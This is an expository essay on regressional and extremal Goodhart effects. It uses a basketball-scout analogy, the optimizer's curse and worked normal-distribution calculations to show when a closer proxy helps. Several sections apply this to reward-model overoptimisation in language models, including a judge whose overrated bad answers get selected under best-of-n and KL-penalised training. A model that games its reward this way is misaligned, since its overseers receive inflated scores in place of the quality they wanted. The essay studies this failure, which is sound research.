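# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, and which of them a closer proxy can fix

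## What are regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, and what makes a proxy closer?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people care about once they start optimising it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship to it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

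Both sentences describe a result but not its cause. There are several causes, and looking for a better measure, the natural response when one fails, works against only some of them.

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post in which Scott Garrabrant first sorted Goodhart effects into kinds, illustrates the regressional effect with a scout who must pick basketball players knowing only their heights. The scout will do better by picking tall players than by picking at random. But he will still be disappointed, because skill depends on a lot besides height, and an unusually tall man is not especially likely to be unusually good in those other respects. The best player at the time of the post was 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

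If the scout could pick the tallest person in recorded history, he would get Robert Wadlow, who reached 8'11" (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The scout learned how height relates to skill from ordinary people, and the extremal effect is that this relationship does not hold for a body like Wadlow's.

Suppose the scout improves his measure by scoring candidates on both height and arm span. His ordinary picks would probably get better. Wadlow's score would probably go up too.

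### Proxy, target and selection

The target, $V$, is the quantity someone wants, and the proxy, $U$, is the measurable quantity they optimise instead. The error, $X$, is the proxy minus the target, so $U = V + X$. This equation holds for any proxy and target on the same scale, because it only defines $X$. The substantive assumptions are about whether $X$ is independent of $V$ and how often $X$ is very large.

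The reference policy is the distribution that outcomes come from before anyone optimises. For the scout, it is the population of candidates. For a language model, it is the model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers adjust the model to raise the score of its outputs. That score serves as $U$ and comes from a reward model, which developers have trained on human preference data.

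Optimising shifts probability towards outcomes with high $U$. The simplest way to do this is to keep every outcome whose proxy value reaches a threshold and discard the rest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this method. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also uses it, but fixes the share of outcomes kept, the top α, and examines what happens as α shrinks to zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same set-up to general-purpose AI.

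Best-of-n means drawing n outcomes from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. With n = 1 there is no optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values of n up to 60,000, with answers from a language model as the outcomes.

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly maximise the average proxy value minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as

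$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_0$ the reference policy, and $\beta$ the price of distance between them. A smaller $\beta$ allows harder optimisation. The distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, taken under the new policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

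Suppose the reference policy produces outcome A 99% of the time and outcome B 1% of the time, and a new policy raises B to 10%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If B instead starts at one in a million and the new policy raises it to 1%, B becomes ten thousand times more likely, but the divergence is only 0.082 nats, because KL multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by the small probability that the new policy gives to B. A policy can therefore make a rare outcome much more likely with little divergence, as long as the outcome's new probability is still small. The theorems on when a KL penalty keeps optimisation safe depend on how large $U$ can be on these rare outcomes.

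Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Symbols differ between papers. Gao and colleagues write X for the target, while Kwa and colleagues use X for the error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines its "proxy gap" as target minus proxy, which reverses the sign. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy.

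| Source | Target | Proxy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | $V$ | $U$ | $X = U - V$ |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | $G$ | $M$ | normal noise, in the regressional model |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | $G$ | $M$ | $\xi = M - G$ |
| Gao and colleagues | $X$ ("gold" reward) | $\hat{X}$ | $Z$ |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | $R$ | $\tilde{R}$ | no symbol |
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | $r^*$ | $\tilde{r}$ | $\Delta = r^* - \tilde{r}$ (opposite sign) |

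### The two effects defined

Manheim and Garrabrant define the regressional effect as the case in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. This can happen even when the noise is unbiased. Suppose the goal $V$ and the noise $X$ are each +1 or −1, decided by separate fair coin tosses, and the proxy is $U = V + X$. $X$ averages zero overall, but if we keep only the cases where $U = 2$, both $V$ and $X$ are +1 in every one. Selecting on $U$ therefore picks out high values of $V$, but $U$ overstates them by 1. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable as long as the metric is inexact.

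How bad the Goodhart effect gets under hard selection depends on how often $X$ takes very large values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A draw exceeds the mean by five standard deviations about 3 times in 10 million, and going from five standard deviations to ten divides that chance by nearly 40 quadrillion. A power law is heavy-tailed. If the probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-3}$ (for $x$ of at least 1), a draw exceeds 5 once in 125 times and 10 once in 1,000 times, so doubling the threshold divides the chance by eight. Kwa and colleagues give the intuition that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, one extreme value is usually responsible. Because $U$ is the sum of $V$ and $X$, the result of hard selection depends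 greatly on which of the two has the heavier tail, and the theorems on independent error make this precise.

The extremal effect occurs when selection pushes outcomes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two kinds. One is model insufficiency, in which the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the ordinary range. For example, a scout might fit a straight line to the relationship between height and skill among men between 1.8 and 2.1 metres tall. The true relationship is a curve, but it bends so slightly in that range that he may never notice. Selecting for height then takes him beyond that range, where the bend is large enough to make his line inaccurate. More data or a richer model could in principle have revealed the curve.

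In a change in regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes past some boundary, so even a correct account of the observed region is wrong beyond it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads wind speeds too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Wadlow looks like another case, since disease rather than ordinary variation produced his height. Studying ordinary players, however carefully, teaches a scout nothing about such a boundary, which makes this the harder of the two for a closer proxy to fix.

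Manheim and Garrabrant's other two kinds are causal Goodhart, where someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the target, and adversarial Goodhart, where agents with other goals exploit the proxy.

Regressional and extremal effects can appear in the same set-up at different strengths of selection. In an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, $U$ and $V$ are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a large disc around the origin are possible. If we draw several points and select the one with the largest $U$, drawing more points at first raises both its $U$ and its $V$, though $V$ rises more slowly. As the number of points grows without limit, the selected point approaches the edge of the disc where $U$ is largest and $V$ is zero. Without the disc, $V$ would keep rising. Hardly any points fall near the edge, so the correlation over the whole disc barely reflects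 the drop in $V$.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's post, says that the regressional kind "isn't Goodhart". The objection has some merit. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, but when a scout picks tall men, a man of a given height is as good a prospect after the selection as before it. The correlation between height and ability does shrink within the selected group, because everyone in it is tall and most of the remaining differences between them are in other traits. The regressional effect still belongs in a comparison because it is the one that a better proxy most obviously reduces.

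The terms are also used loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies "regressional" to any proxy whose correlation with the true objective weakens under optimisation pressure, which includes much of what Manheim and Garrabrant would call extremal.

### What "closer" can mean

*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends more tightly correlated proxies only for the regressional effect. For the extremal effect, it recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it lies far outside the familiar range. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a proxy can be closer in ways other than tighter correlation, and some of these are relevant to the extremal effect too.

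Correlation (ρ) is the linear correlation of $U$ and $V$ under the reference policy. When $X$ is independent of $V$, El-Mhamdi and Hoang note, it depends only on the ratio ε of the error's standard deviation to the target's:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

A proxy that correlates at 0.9 with its target still has an error with about half the target's spread (ε ≈ 0.48). Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In their traffic simulator, average vehicle speed meets this definition as a proxy for short commutes, given how people normally drive. The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to diverge by any amount on states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage because real proxies behave this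 way.

A proxy can have a lower mean squared error, the average of $(U - V)^2$ under the reference policy, without being any better for selection. Suppose $U = V + X$, where $V$ and $X$ are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The mean squared error of $U$ is then 1 and that of $U/2$ is 0.5, so $U/2$ forecasts $V$ more accurately. But $U$ and $U/2$ rank all outcomes identically, so best-of-n picks the same winner with either. Under a KL penalty, halving $U$ has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

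Worst-case error is the largest gap between the proxy $U$ and the target $V$ over all outcomes, however rare. If the gap never exceeds $c$, the outcome with the highest $U$ has a target value within $2c$ of the best available, however hard anyone optimises, because $U$ overstates that outcome's value by at most $c$ and understates the best outcome's value by at most $c$. Some work on robust reinforcement learning assumes such a bound. Laidlaw and colleagues think this assumption is unrealistic because they found that in many realistic cases the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

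To avoid Wadlow, the scout needed a measure that was accurate on the people his search would turn up, not a bound on its error over every conceivable body. In general, this means low error under the optimised policy, which produces the outcomes that optimisation selects. Correlation and mean squared error, unlike worst-case error and accuracy on optimised outcomes, are averages under the reference policy, so one Wadlow among millions of men hardly changes them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes strong optimisation as pushing a model's outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covers. A good average gives little assurance of accuracy there. Still, "a closer proxy" without further qualification means one with higher correlation or lower average error under the reference policy, because people can measure these before they optimise.

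Accuracy on optimised outcomes is much harder to measure in advance, because it depends on how strongly the proxy will be optimised and because a different proxy would select different outcomes. With access to the true reward, one can at least track this accuracy during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, proposes a rolling correlation between proxy and true reward over recent outputs, which should stay near 1 while the proxy is working well and drift towards zero or below otherwise. But as with the scout's squad of tall men, the correlation can fall simply because the outputs have become alike in $U$, while the target is no worse than before.

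## How much does a higher correlation help when the error is ordinary noise?

A target can keep rising while its correlation with the proxy falls within the selected group. When the target and the error are both normally distributed, we can calculate how far each moves.

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$, and measure both from their averages under the reference policy, so that each has mean zero. Variances of independent quantities add, so $\sigma_U^2 = \sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2$, and squaring El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for the correlation gives

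$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2},$$

which is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the target.

Now split the target into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder, $V = \rho^2 U + W$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the covariance of $U$ with $V$ is $\sigma_V^2$, so that of $W$ with $U$ is $\sigma_V^2 - \rho^2\sigma_U^2 = 0$. For jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence, so $W$ averages zero however high a value of $U$ we select. This gives

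$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \rho^2 u, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X \mid U = u] = (1 - \rho^2)\,u.$$

The second expression is the expected overestimate. With a correlation of 0.9, a score of 10 consists on average of 8.1 of target and 1.9 of error. With a correlation of 0.5, it consists of 2.5 of target and 7.5 of error. The regressional effect reduces every score by the same proportion, so a higher score always means a higher expected target. This follows from joint normality, which makes the expected target a straight-line function of the score, whether the score is one standard deviation above the mean or five.

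### What best-of-n gains

It is easier to compare proxies in standard deviations, because their raw scales can differ. A candidate who is $z$ standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, $\rho z$ standard deviations above average on the target. Best-of-n picks the candidate with the largest $z$ out of $n$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the expected target value of the pick is

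$$\rho\, m_n\, \sigma_V.$$

$m_n$ has no general exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online essay, lists values up to $n = 200$, including 1.54 for $n = 10$ and 2.51 for $n = 100$. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article, gives the approximation $(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$, which is 3.24 at $n = 1{,}000$.

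The table applies these values to three correlations and to a perfect proxy. Each cell shows the expected gain in the target, followed in brackets by how much the proxy overestimates that gain. Both are in standard deviations of the target.

| Correlation | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 (2.31) | 1.25 (3.76) | 1.62 (4.86) |
| 0.9 | 1.38 (0.32) | 2.26 (0.53) | 2.92 (0.68) |
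| 0.99 | 1.52 (0.03) | 2.48 (0.05) | 3.21 (0.07) |
| 1 | 1.54 (0) | 2.51 (0) | 3.24 (0) |

The gain is proportional to the correlation at every $n$. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the gain by 80%, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 10%. The overestimate still shrinks by a factor of about ten between 0.9 and 0.99. Someone who wants to know how good the pick is therefore has more reason to make that last improvement than someone who only wants a good pick.

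Such improvements can require many more measurements. Suppose that each scout's opinion correlates at 0.5 with ability and that the scouts' errors are independent and have the same variance. Averaging $k$ opinions divides the error variance by $k$, so it takes 13 opinions to reach a correlation of 0.9 and 148 to reach 0.99. The second step multiplies the number of scouts by about as much as the first, but it raises the correlation by only 0.09, compared with 0.4 for the first.

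More draws can partly substitute for a closer proxy, though often poorly. Eighteen draws with a correlation of 0.9 do slightly better than a thousand with a correlation of 0.5. To match a hundred draws at 0.9, the weaker proxy would need roughly 180,000, because $m_n$ grows slowly. But when the correlation is already 0.9, going from 100 draws to 200 raises the expected target by 9.5%, almost as much as improving the correlation to 0.99 would. In this model, more draws keep raising the expected target, as does lowering $\beta$ under a KL penalty.

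### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the overestimate the optimizer's curse, a term that seems to come from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options, takes the one with the highest estimate and later finds out what it was worth. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same mechanism to explain why the checkout lane a shopper chooses tends to be slower than expected.

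The simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints from the paper in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. These are the values of $m_n$ again. Because the true values are all zero, the highest estimate consists entirely of error.

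Normal errors are not necessary for the curse, and the proof in Ben-Haim's notes takes two inequalities. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$U_{i^*} - V_{i^*} \;\ge\; U_{i^*} - V_{i'} \;\ge\; U_{i'} - V_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $i'$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased given the true values and the choice of $i'$ doesn't depend on the estimates. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages zero or more. The errors can have any shape and can depend on one another.

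Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, with the same noise as before, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time at $\Delta = 1$ and 92% of the time at $\Delta = 2$. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and 0.21 respectively. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does.

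Errors do less harm when the options share them. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average overestimate is zero. Similarly, if a reward model scores every answer to a question too high by the same amount, the error doesn't change which answer scores highest. Such an error lowers the correlation measured across many questions, but removing it wouldn't improve the choice among answers to any one question.

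### What Bayes corrects

People often respond to the curse with the advice to "use Bayes". Smith and Winkler's own remedy is of this kind. The decision maker starts with a prior, a distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, combines it with the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means, the average true value given everything observed. In the normal model with mean zero, the posterior mean is $\rho^2 u$, the discounted score from the regression formula. If the average candidate has value $\mu$ rather than zero, it is

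$$\rho^2 u + (1 - \rho^2)\mu,$$

so a noisier score moves further towards the average.

This removes the expected disappointment. A posterior mean already takes account of all the scores, including which one is highest, so choosing the largest posterior mean adds no information. But the correction does not necessarily improve the choice. If every candidate has the same prior and the same amount of noise, it leaves their order unchanged, as halving $U$ does, and the scout signs the same player with more realistic expectations of him.

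The choice can change when candidates differ in noise. Suppose ability has variance 1, and the scout has seen player A in one short video and player B over a full season. A scores 3 with a noise variance of 3, so his posterior mean is 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75. B scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25, so his posterior mean is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. B is therefore the better choice, even though A has the higher raw score.

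Different priors can have the same effect. Suppose both scores are equally noisy, with $\rho^2 = 0.5$. A player from a league with average ability 0 scores 2.2, and one from a league with average ability 1 scores 2. Their posterior means are 1.1 and 1.5, so the scout should prefer the player with the lower score. In both examples, the posterior mean improves the decision because it includes information that the raw score leaves out, which in effect makes it a closer proxy.

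Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions for this remedy come from. A hierarchical model gives a partial answer, because it estimates the prior from the candidates themselves. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the noise is known to have a variance of 3, the true values must have a variance of about 1, and the right discount factor is 0.25. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did the post's author in an article published independently a year later. The calculation still requires knowing how noisy the scores are. If the scout thought the noise variance was only 1, he would use a factor of 0.75 and continue to be disappointed.

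Shrinkage can still be useful when its assumptions are imperfect. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested one such method in simulations and at Meta Platforms. They report that its estimates were less biased than those of existing methods and its intervals contained the true value more reliably, even when the data substantially violated the model's assumptions. This is evidence that the method better estimates how good the winners are, but not that it picks better winners.

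### Why the top scorer is often not the best

A scout who accepts the discount may still be surprised that his highest-scoring candidate is so often not the best one. Lewis (2014) collected examples of this pattern in *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Basketball players are tall, but many thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player do not play in the league. Elite tennis players serve fast, but the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best of their time.

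Lewis guesses that extremal effects are common, as when very great height makes a player less agile, or too much serving practice leads a tennis player to neglect the rest of the game. But he thinks the pattern is too widespread for such trade-offs to explain all of it, and he shows that it appears even without them. A scatter plot of two correlated normal variables is roughly a tilted ellipse. Because the ellipse has no sharp corner at its upper right, its rightmost point, where the proxy is highest, lies a little below its topmost point, where the target is highest. A higher correlation makes the ellipse narrower and brings the two points closer together, but they coincide only when the correlation is perfect.

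Lewis also explains the pattern by the number of candidates at each level. In his simplified example, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. He estimates that if 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The smarter group is one unit richer on average. But the most conscientious of 10 people is expected to be only 1.54 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.04 for the most conscientious of 500. The richest member of the smarter group therefore has an expected wealth of about 5.5, compared with about 6.0 for the richest member of the larger group.

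A commenter on the essay applied this to basketball, comparing the best ten players among the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34 with the best ten among the next 100,000. The commenter roughly estimated that the two teams would be about equally good. The first pool is about four inches (10 cm) taller on average, but the second has a hundred times as many people.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also covers the chance that the same candidate tops both lists. With two candidates, the chance is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is two in three when the correlation is 0.5. In the essay's simulations, a 50% chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 with 10 candidates and 0.91 with 100. For any correlation below 1, the chance keeps falling as the pool grows.

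But the top scorer may be only slightly worse than the best candidate. The best of $n$ candidates has an expected target value of $m_n$ standard deviations and the top scorer $\rho m_n$, so the average loss is $(1 - \rho)m_n$. With a hundred candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the scout misses the best player slightly more than half the time, yet his pick is on average only a quarter of a standard deviation worse. Height can also matter even if the tallest man is not the best player, since in a large enough pool we should expect them to be different people even when the correlation is 0.99.

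Lewis's numerical example of the discount needs a small correction. He writes that with an R-squared of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on a predictor should be about two above average on the outcome. That is true for a correlation of 0.5, which means an R-squared of 0.25. An R-squared of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, so the expected outcome would be 2.8 standard deviations above average.

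### When the error depends on the target

So far the error has been independent of the target, and in practice it may not be. A scout might overrate good players because they are famous, or underrate them because their best work is hard to see. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence while keeping $V$ and $X$ jointly normal. Write $a$ for the variance of the target, $b$ for the variance of the error and $c$ for their covariance. They select every outcome whose proxy value exceeds a threshold $m$, and show that as $m$ grows

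$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \;\sim\; \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

The target's conditional mean grows in proportion to the threshold, without limit. Meanwhile the correlation between proxy and target inside the selected group goes to zero:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(V, U \mid U > m) \;\sim\; \frac{(a + c)\sqrt{a + b + 2c}}{m\sqrt{ab - c^2}}.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. They reserve "strong" for cases where optimising the proxy drives the target to its minimum, and their example has a heavy-tailed error.

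As with the scout's squad of tall men, the correlation falls because the selected outcomes have similar values of $U$. If the overall correlation is 0.9, it falls to 0.54 among the top 1% of outcomes and 0.36 among the top one in a million. The average target value is 2.4 standard deviations above the overall mean in the first group and 4.5 in the second.

Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for the mean under the condition that the target has a larger variance than the error. This is sufficient, but a weaker condition will do. The growth rate is positive whenever $a + c > 0$, since its denominator is the variance of $U$. And $a + c$ is the covariance of $V$ with $U$, because

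$$\mathrm{Cov}(V, U) = \mathrm{Cov}(V, V + X) = a + c.$$

When the proxy and target are jointly normal, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the target as long as their correlation is positive, however weak. A proxy with a correlation of 0.1 is mostly noise, and if its error is independent of the target, that error has about a hundred times the target's variance. Selecting hard on such a proxy is inefficient but still helps.

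To see what a closer proxy adds, put the threshold and the target in standard deviations. The limit then becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m]}{\sigma_V} \;\sim\; \rho\, \frac{m}{\sigma_U}.$$

The rate of growth is the correlation itself, as it was with independent error, and the formula for best-of-n carries over unchanged.

Holding the threshold $m$ fixed, Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a positive covariance between target and error lowers the target's conditional mean and a negative one raises it. But the same $m$ can be a strict cut-off for one proxy and a lenient one for another, so the units matter when comparing proxies. The next table compares three covariances, first per unit of threshold and then under best-of-n, with the target's variance set to 1 and the error's to 0.25.

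| Covariance of target and error | Target gained per unit of threshold | Correlation of proxy and target | Gain at n = 100 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 2.34 |

A fixed threshold makes the proxy with a covariance of −0.4 look much the best and the one with 0.2 look the worst. But someone who draws a hundred candidates and keeps the top scorer does best with the 0.2 proxy and equally well with the other two. An error that tends to be high when the target is high exaggerates the scores of good candidates more, but in this example it also makes the ranking more reliable.

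## Why can a highly correlated proxy still fail in regions the data rarely reach?

If proxy and target are jointly normal, harder selection on the proxy keeps raising the target as long as their correlation is positive. Without joint normality, even a correlation of 0.998 does not guarantee this. Correlation and mean squared error are averages under the reference policy, so they give almost no weight to outcomes that policy rarely produces, but an optimiser can move all of the probability to those outcomes.

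Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of this in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A language model gives either a good answer, worth 0, or one of several bad answers, each worth −1. An automated judge scores the good answer correctly but overrates the bad ones. If it scores each bad answer +1, and the model gives a bad answer only 0.1% of the time, the judge's mean squared error is just 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

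A developer who reads 100 of the model's answers has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, and would then conclude that the judge is always right. But best-of-5,000 draws at least one bad answer more than 99% of the time, and it always selects a bad answer when it draws one. Optimising under a KL penalty can also produce mostly bad answers. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so at $\beta = 0.1$ bad answers make up 96% of the output. A policy that gives only bad answers can have a KL divergence of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, less than that of best-of-60,000.

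The correlation would have revealed the problem if the developer's sample had included a bad answer, because the judge's score rises exactly when the true value falls. The correlation can also be excellent when the good answers vary in quality.

### A proxy with a correlation of 0.998

In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target $V$ is standard normal. The error $X$ is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every value of $V$. If it were also independent of $V$, selecting harder on the proxy $U = V + X$ would raise the target without limit. But the error's spread depends on $V$, and as a result the target does not rise without limit.

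An outcome can reach a high score $t$ in two ways. Its target value can be at least $t$, or its target value can lie in the window from −1 to 1 and a large error can make up the difference. A large error is much more likely than an equally large target value, since an error of 10 is five standard deviations above average and a target value of 10 is ten. At high thresholds, almost every selected outcome therefore has a target value in the window.

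The expected target tends to 1 as $t$ grows, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. An outcome with $V = 1$ needs an error of only $t - 1$ to reach the threshold, while one with $V = 0$ needs an error of $t$. The smaller error becomes relatively more likely as $t$ grows, so selection eventually concentrates at the window's upper edge. The expected target approaches 1 slowly and is still only 0.57 at $t = 10$. Kwa and colleagues' main point still holds, because the target stays bounded however high the score goes.

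This proxy has a correlation of only 0.52 with the target, so its failure may not seem surprising. Now narrow the window to values of $V$ between −0.001 and 0.001, and leave everything else unchanged. Only about 8 outcomes in 10,000 now have any error, and the variance of $X$ falls to 0.0032. Since $X$ is uncorrelated with $V$, the correlation of proxy and target is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.0032}} \approx 0.998.$$

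The table shows what happens as selection on this proxy gets harder.

| Threshold on the proxy | Share of outcomes kept | Average target value | Kept outcomes that have an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.36 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 710 | 3.16 | 4% |
| 3.4 | 1 in 2,800 | 3.31 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.69 | 36% |
| 5 | 1 in 190,000 | 0.28 | 95% |
| 6 | 1 in 930,000 | 0.006 | 99.9% |

The average target peaks at about 3.3, when selection keeps the top one in 2,800 outcomes by proxy. When it keeps about one in 34,000, half of the outcomes kept have an error, and with stricter selection the average target falls towards 0.001, the upper edge of the narrower window. If the error had been independent normal noise with the same overall variance, the correlation would also have been 0.998, but the top one in 930,000 would have had an average target of about 4.9.

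Adding more noise to the proxy can improve the result. Suppose every outcome had an independent error with variance 4, not just those in the window. The correlation would drop to 0.45, yet the top one in 930,000 by proxy would have an average target of 2.2. Outcomes with a high target could then get large errors too, whereas in the narrow-window version only mediocre outcomes can, so severe selection favors them. The narrow-window proxy, with its correlation of 0.998, is much better than the noisier one under mild selection but much worse under severe selection.

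Narrowing the window further delays the failure. With a window from −0.000001 to 0.000001, the correlation is 0.999998, and selection has to keep only about one outcome in 450 million before half of those kept have an error. Making the window a thousand times narrower therefore raises the KL divergence at which this happens from 10.4 nats to 19.9, a little less than double. But as selection gets stronger, the target value still ends up close to zero.

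Someone who knew about the window could avoid the problem by ranking outcomes by their posterior mean. With the window at ±0.001, the expected target rises with the score until it reaches 3.5 at a score of about 3.8, then falls to 0.9 at a score of 5 and 0.02 at a score of 6. A score of 3.8 would therefore rank above a score of 6. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, accept that a Bayesian solution works in principle for extremal Goodhart, if one trusts the probability distribution behind it. They doubt that a prior can anticipate the problems with proposals heavily optimised to look good to that prior. A sample of 100 outcomes has a 92% chance of containing none from the window, so a prior fitted to the sample would probably treat the score as exact.

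### Regret and coverage

Demski and Garrabrant bound how much error optimisation can bring out when we choose at random among the top fraction $f$ of outcomes. If the average size of the error under the reference policy is $c$, the average overestimate among the chosen outcomes is at most $c/f$, because in the worst case all of the error lies within that fraction. Keeping the top 1% can therefore multiply the average error by up to 100.

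A similar bound holds for any new policy $\pi$. The average error under $\pi$ equals the average under the reference policy $\pi_0$ of the error times the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_0$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X^2]}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{2}\right].$$

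The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is 1 when $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the same, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more weight to outcomes that $\pi_0$ rarely produces. For a policy that keeps the top fraction $f$, it is $1/f$. If $\pi$ gives any weight to an outcome that $\pi_0$ never produces, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound for reward models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, with the reward model's training data in place of the reference policy. If the optimised policy stays close to the training data, a low average error limits how misleading the proxy can be, and halving the root mean squared error halves that limit.

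But the bound weakens quickly as optimisation gets stronger. When no two outcomes tie, the coverage coefficient of best-of-n is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root mean squared error is 0.01. The average overestimate is then at most 0.22 for best-of-1,000. For best-of-60,000 the bound is 1.73, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1 on this scale.

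Two complications make the bound harder to use in practice. Users' questions can differ from those in the training data, just as the answers can. Tang and colleagues show that the amplifications from these two shifts multiply, so a factor of 3 from new questions and 10 from new answers allows a total of 30. They also point out that developers usually can't observe the mean squared error directly, because their data record which of two answers people preferred, not how good each answer was.

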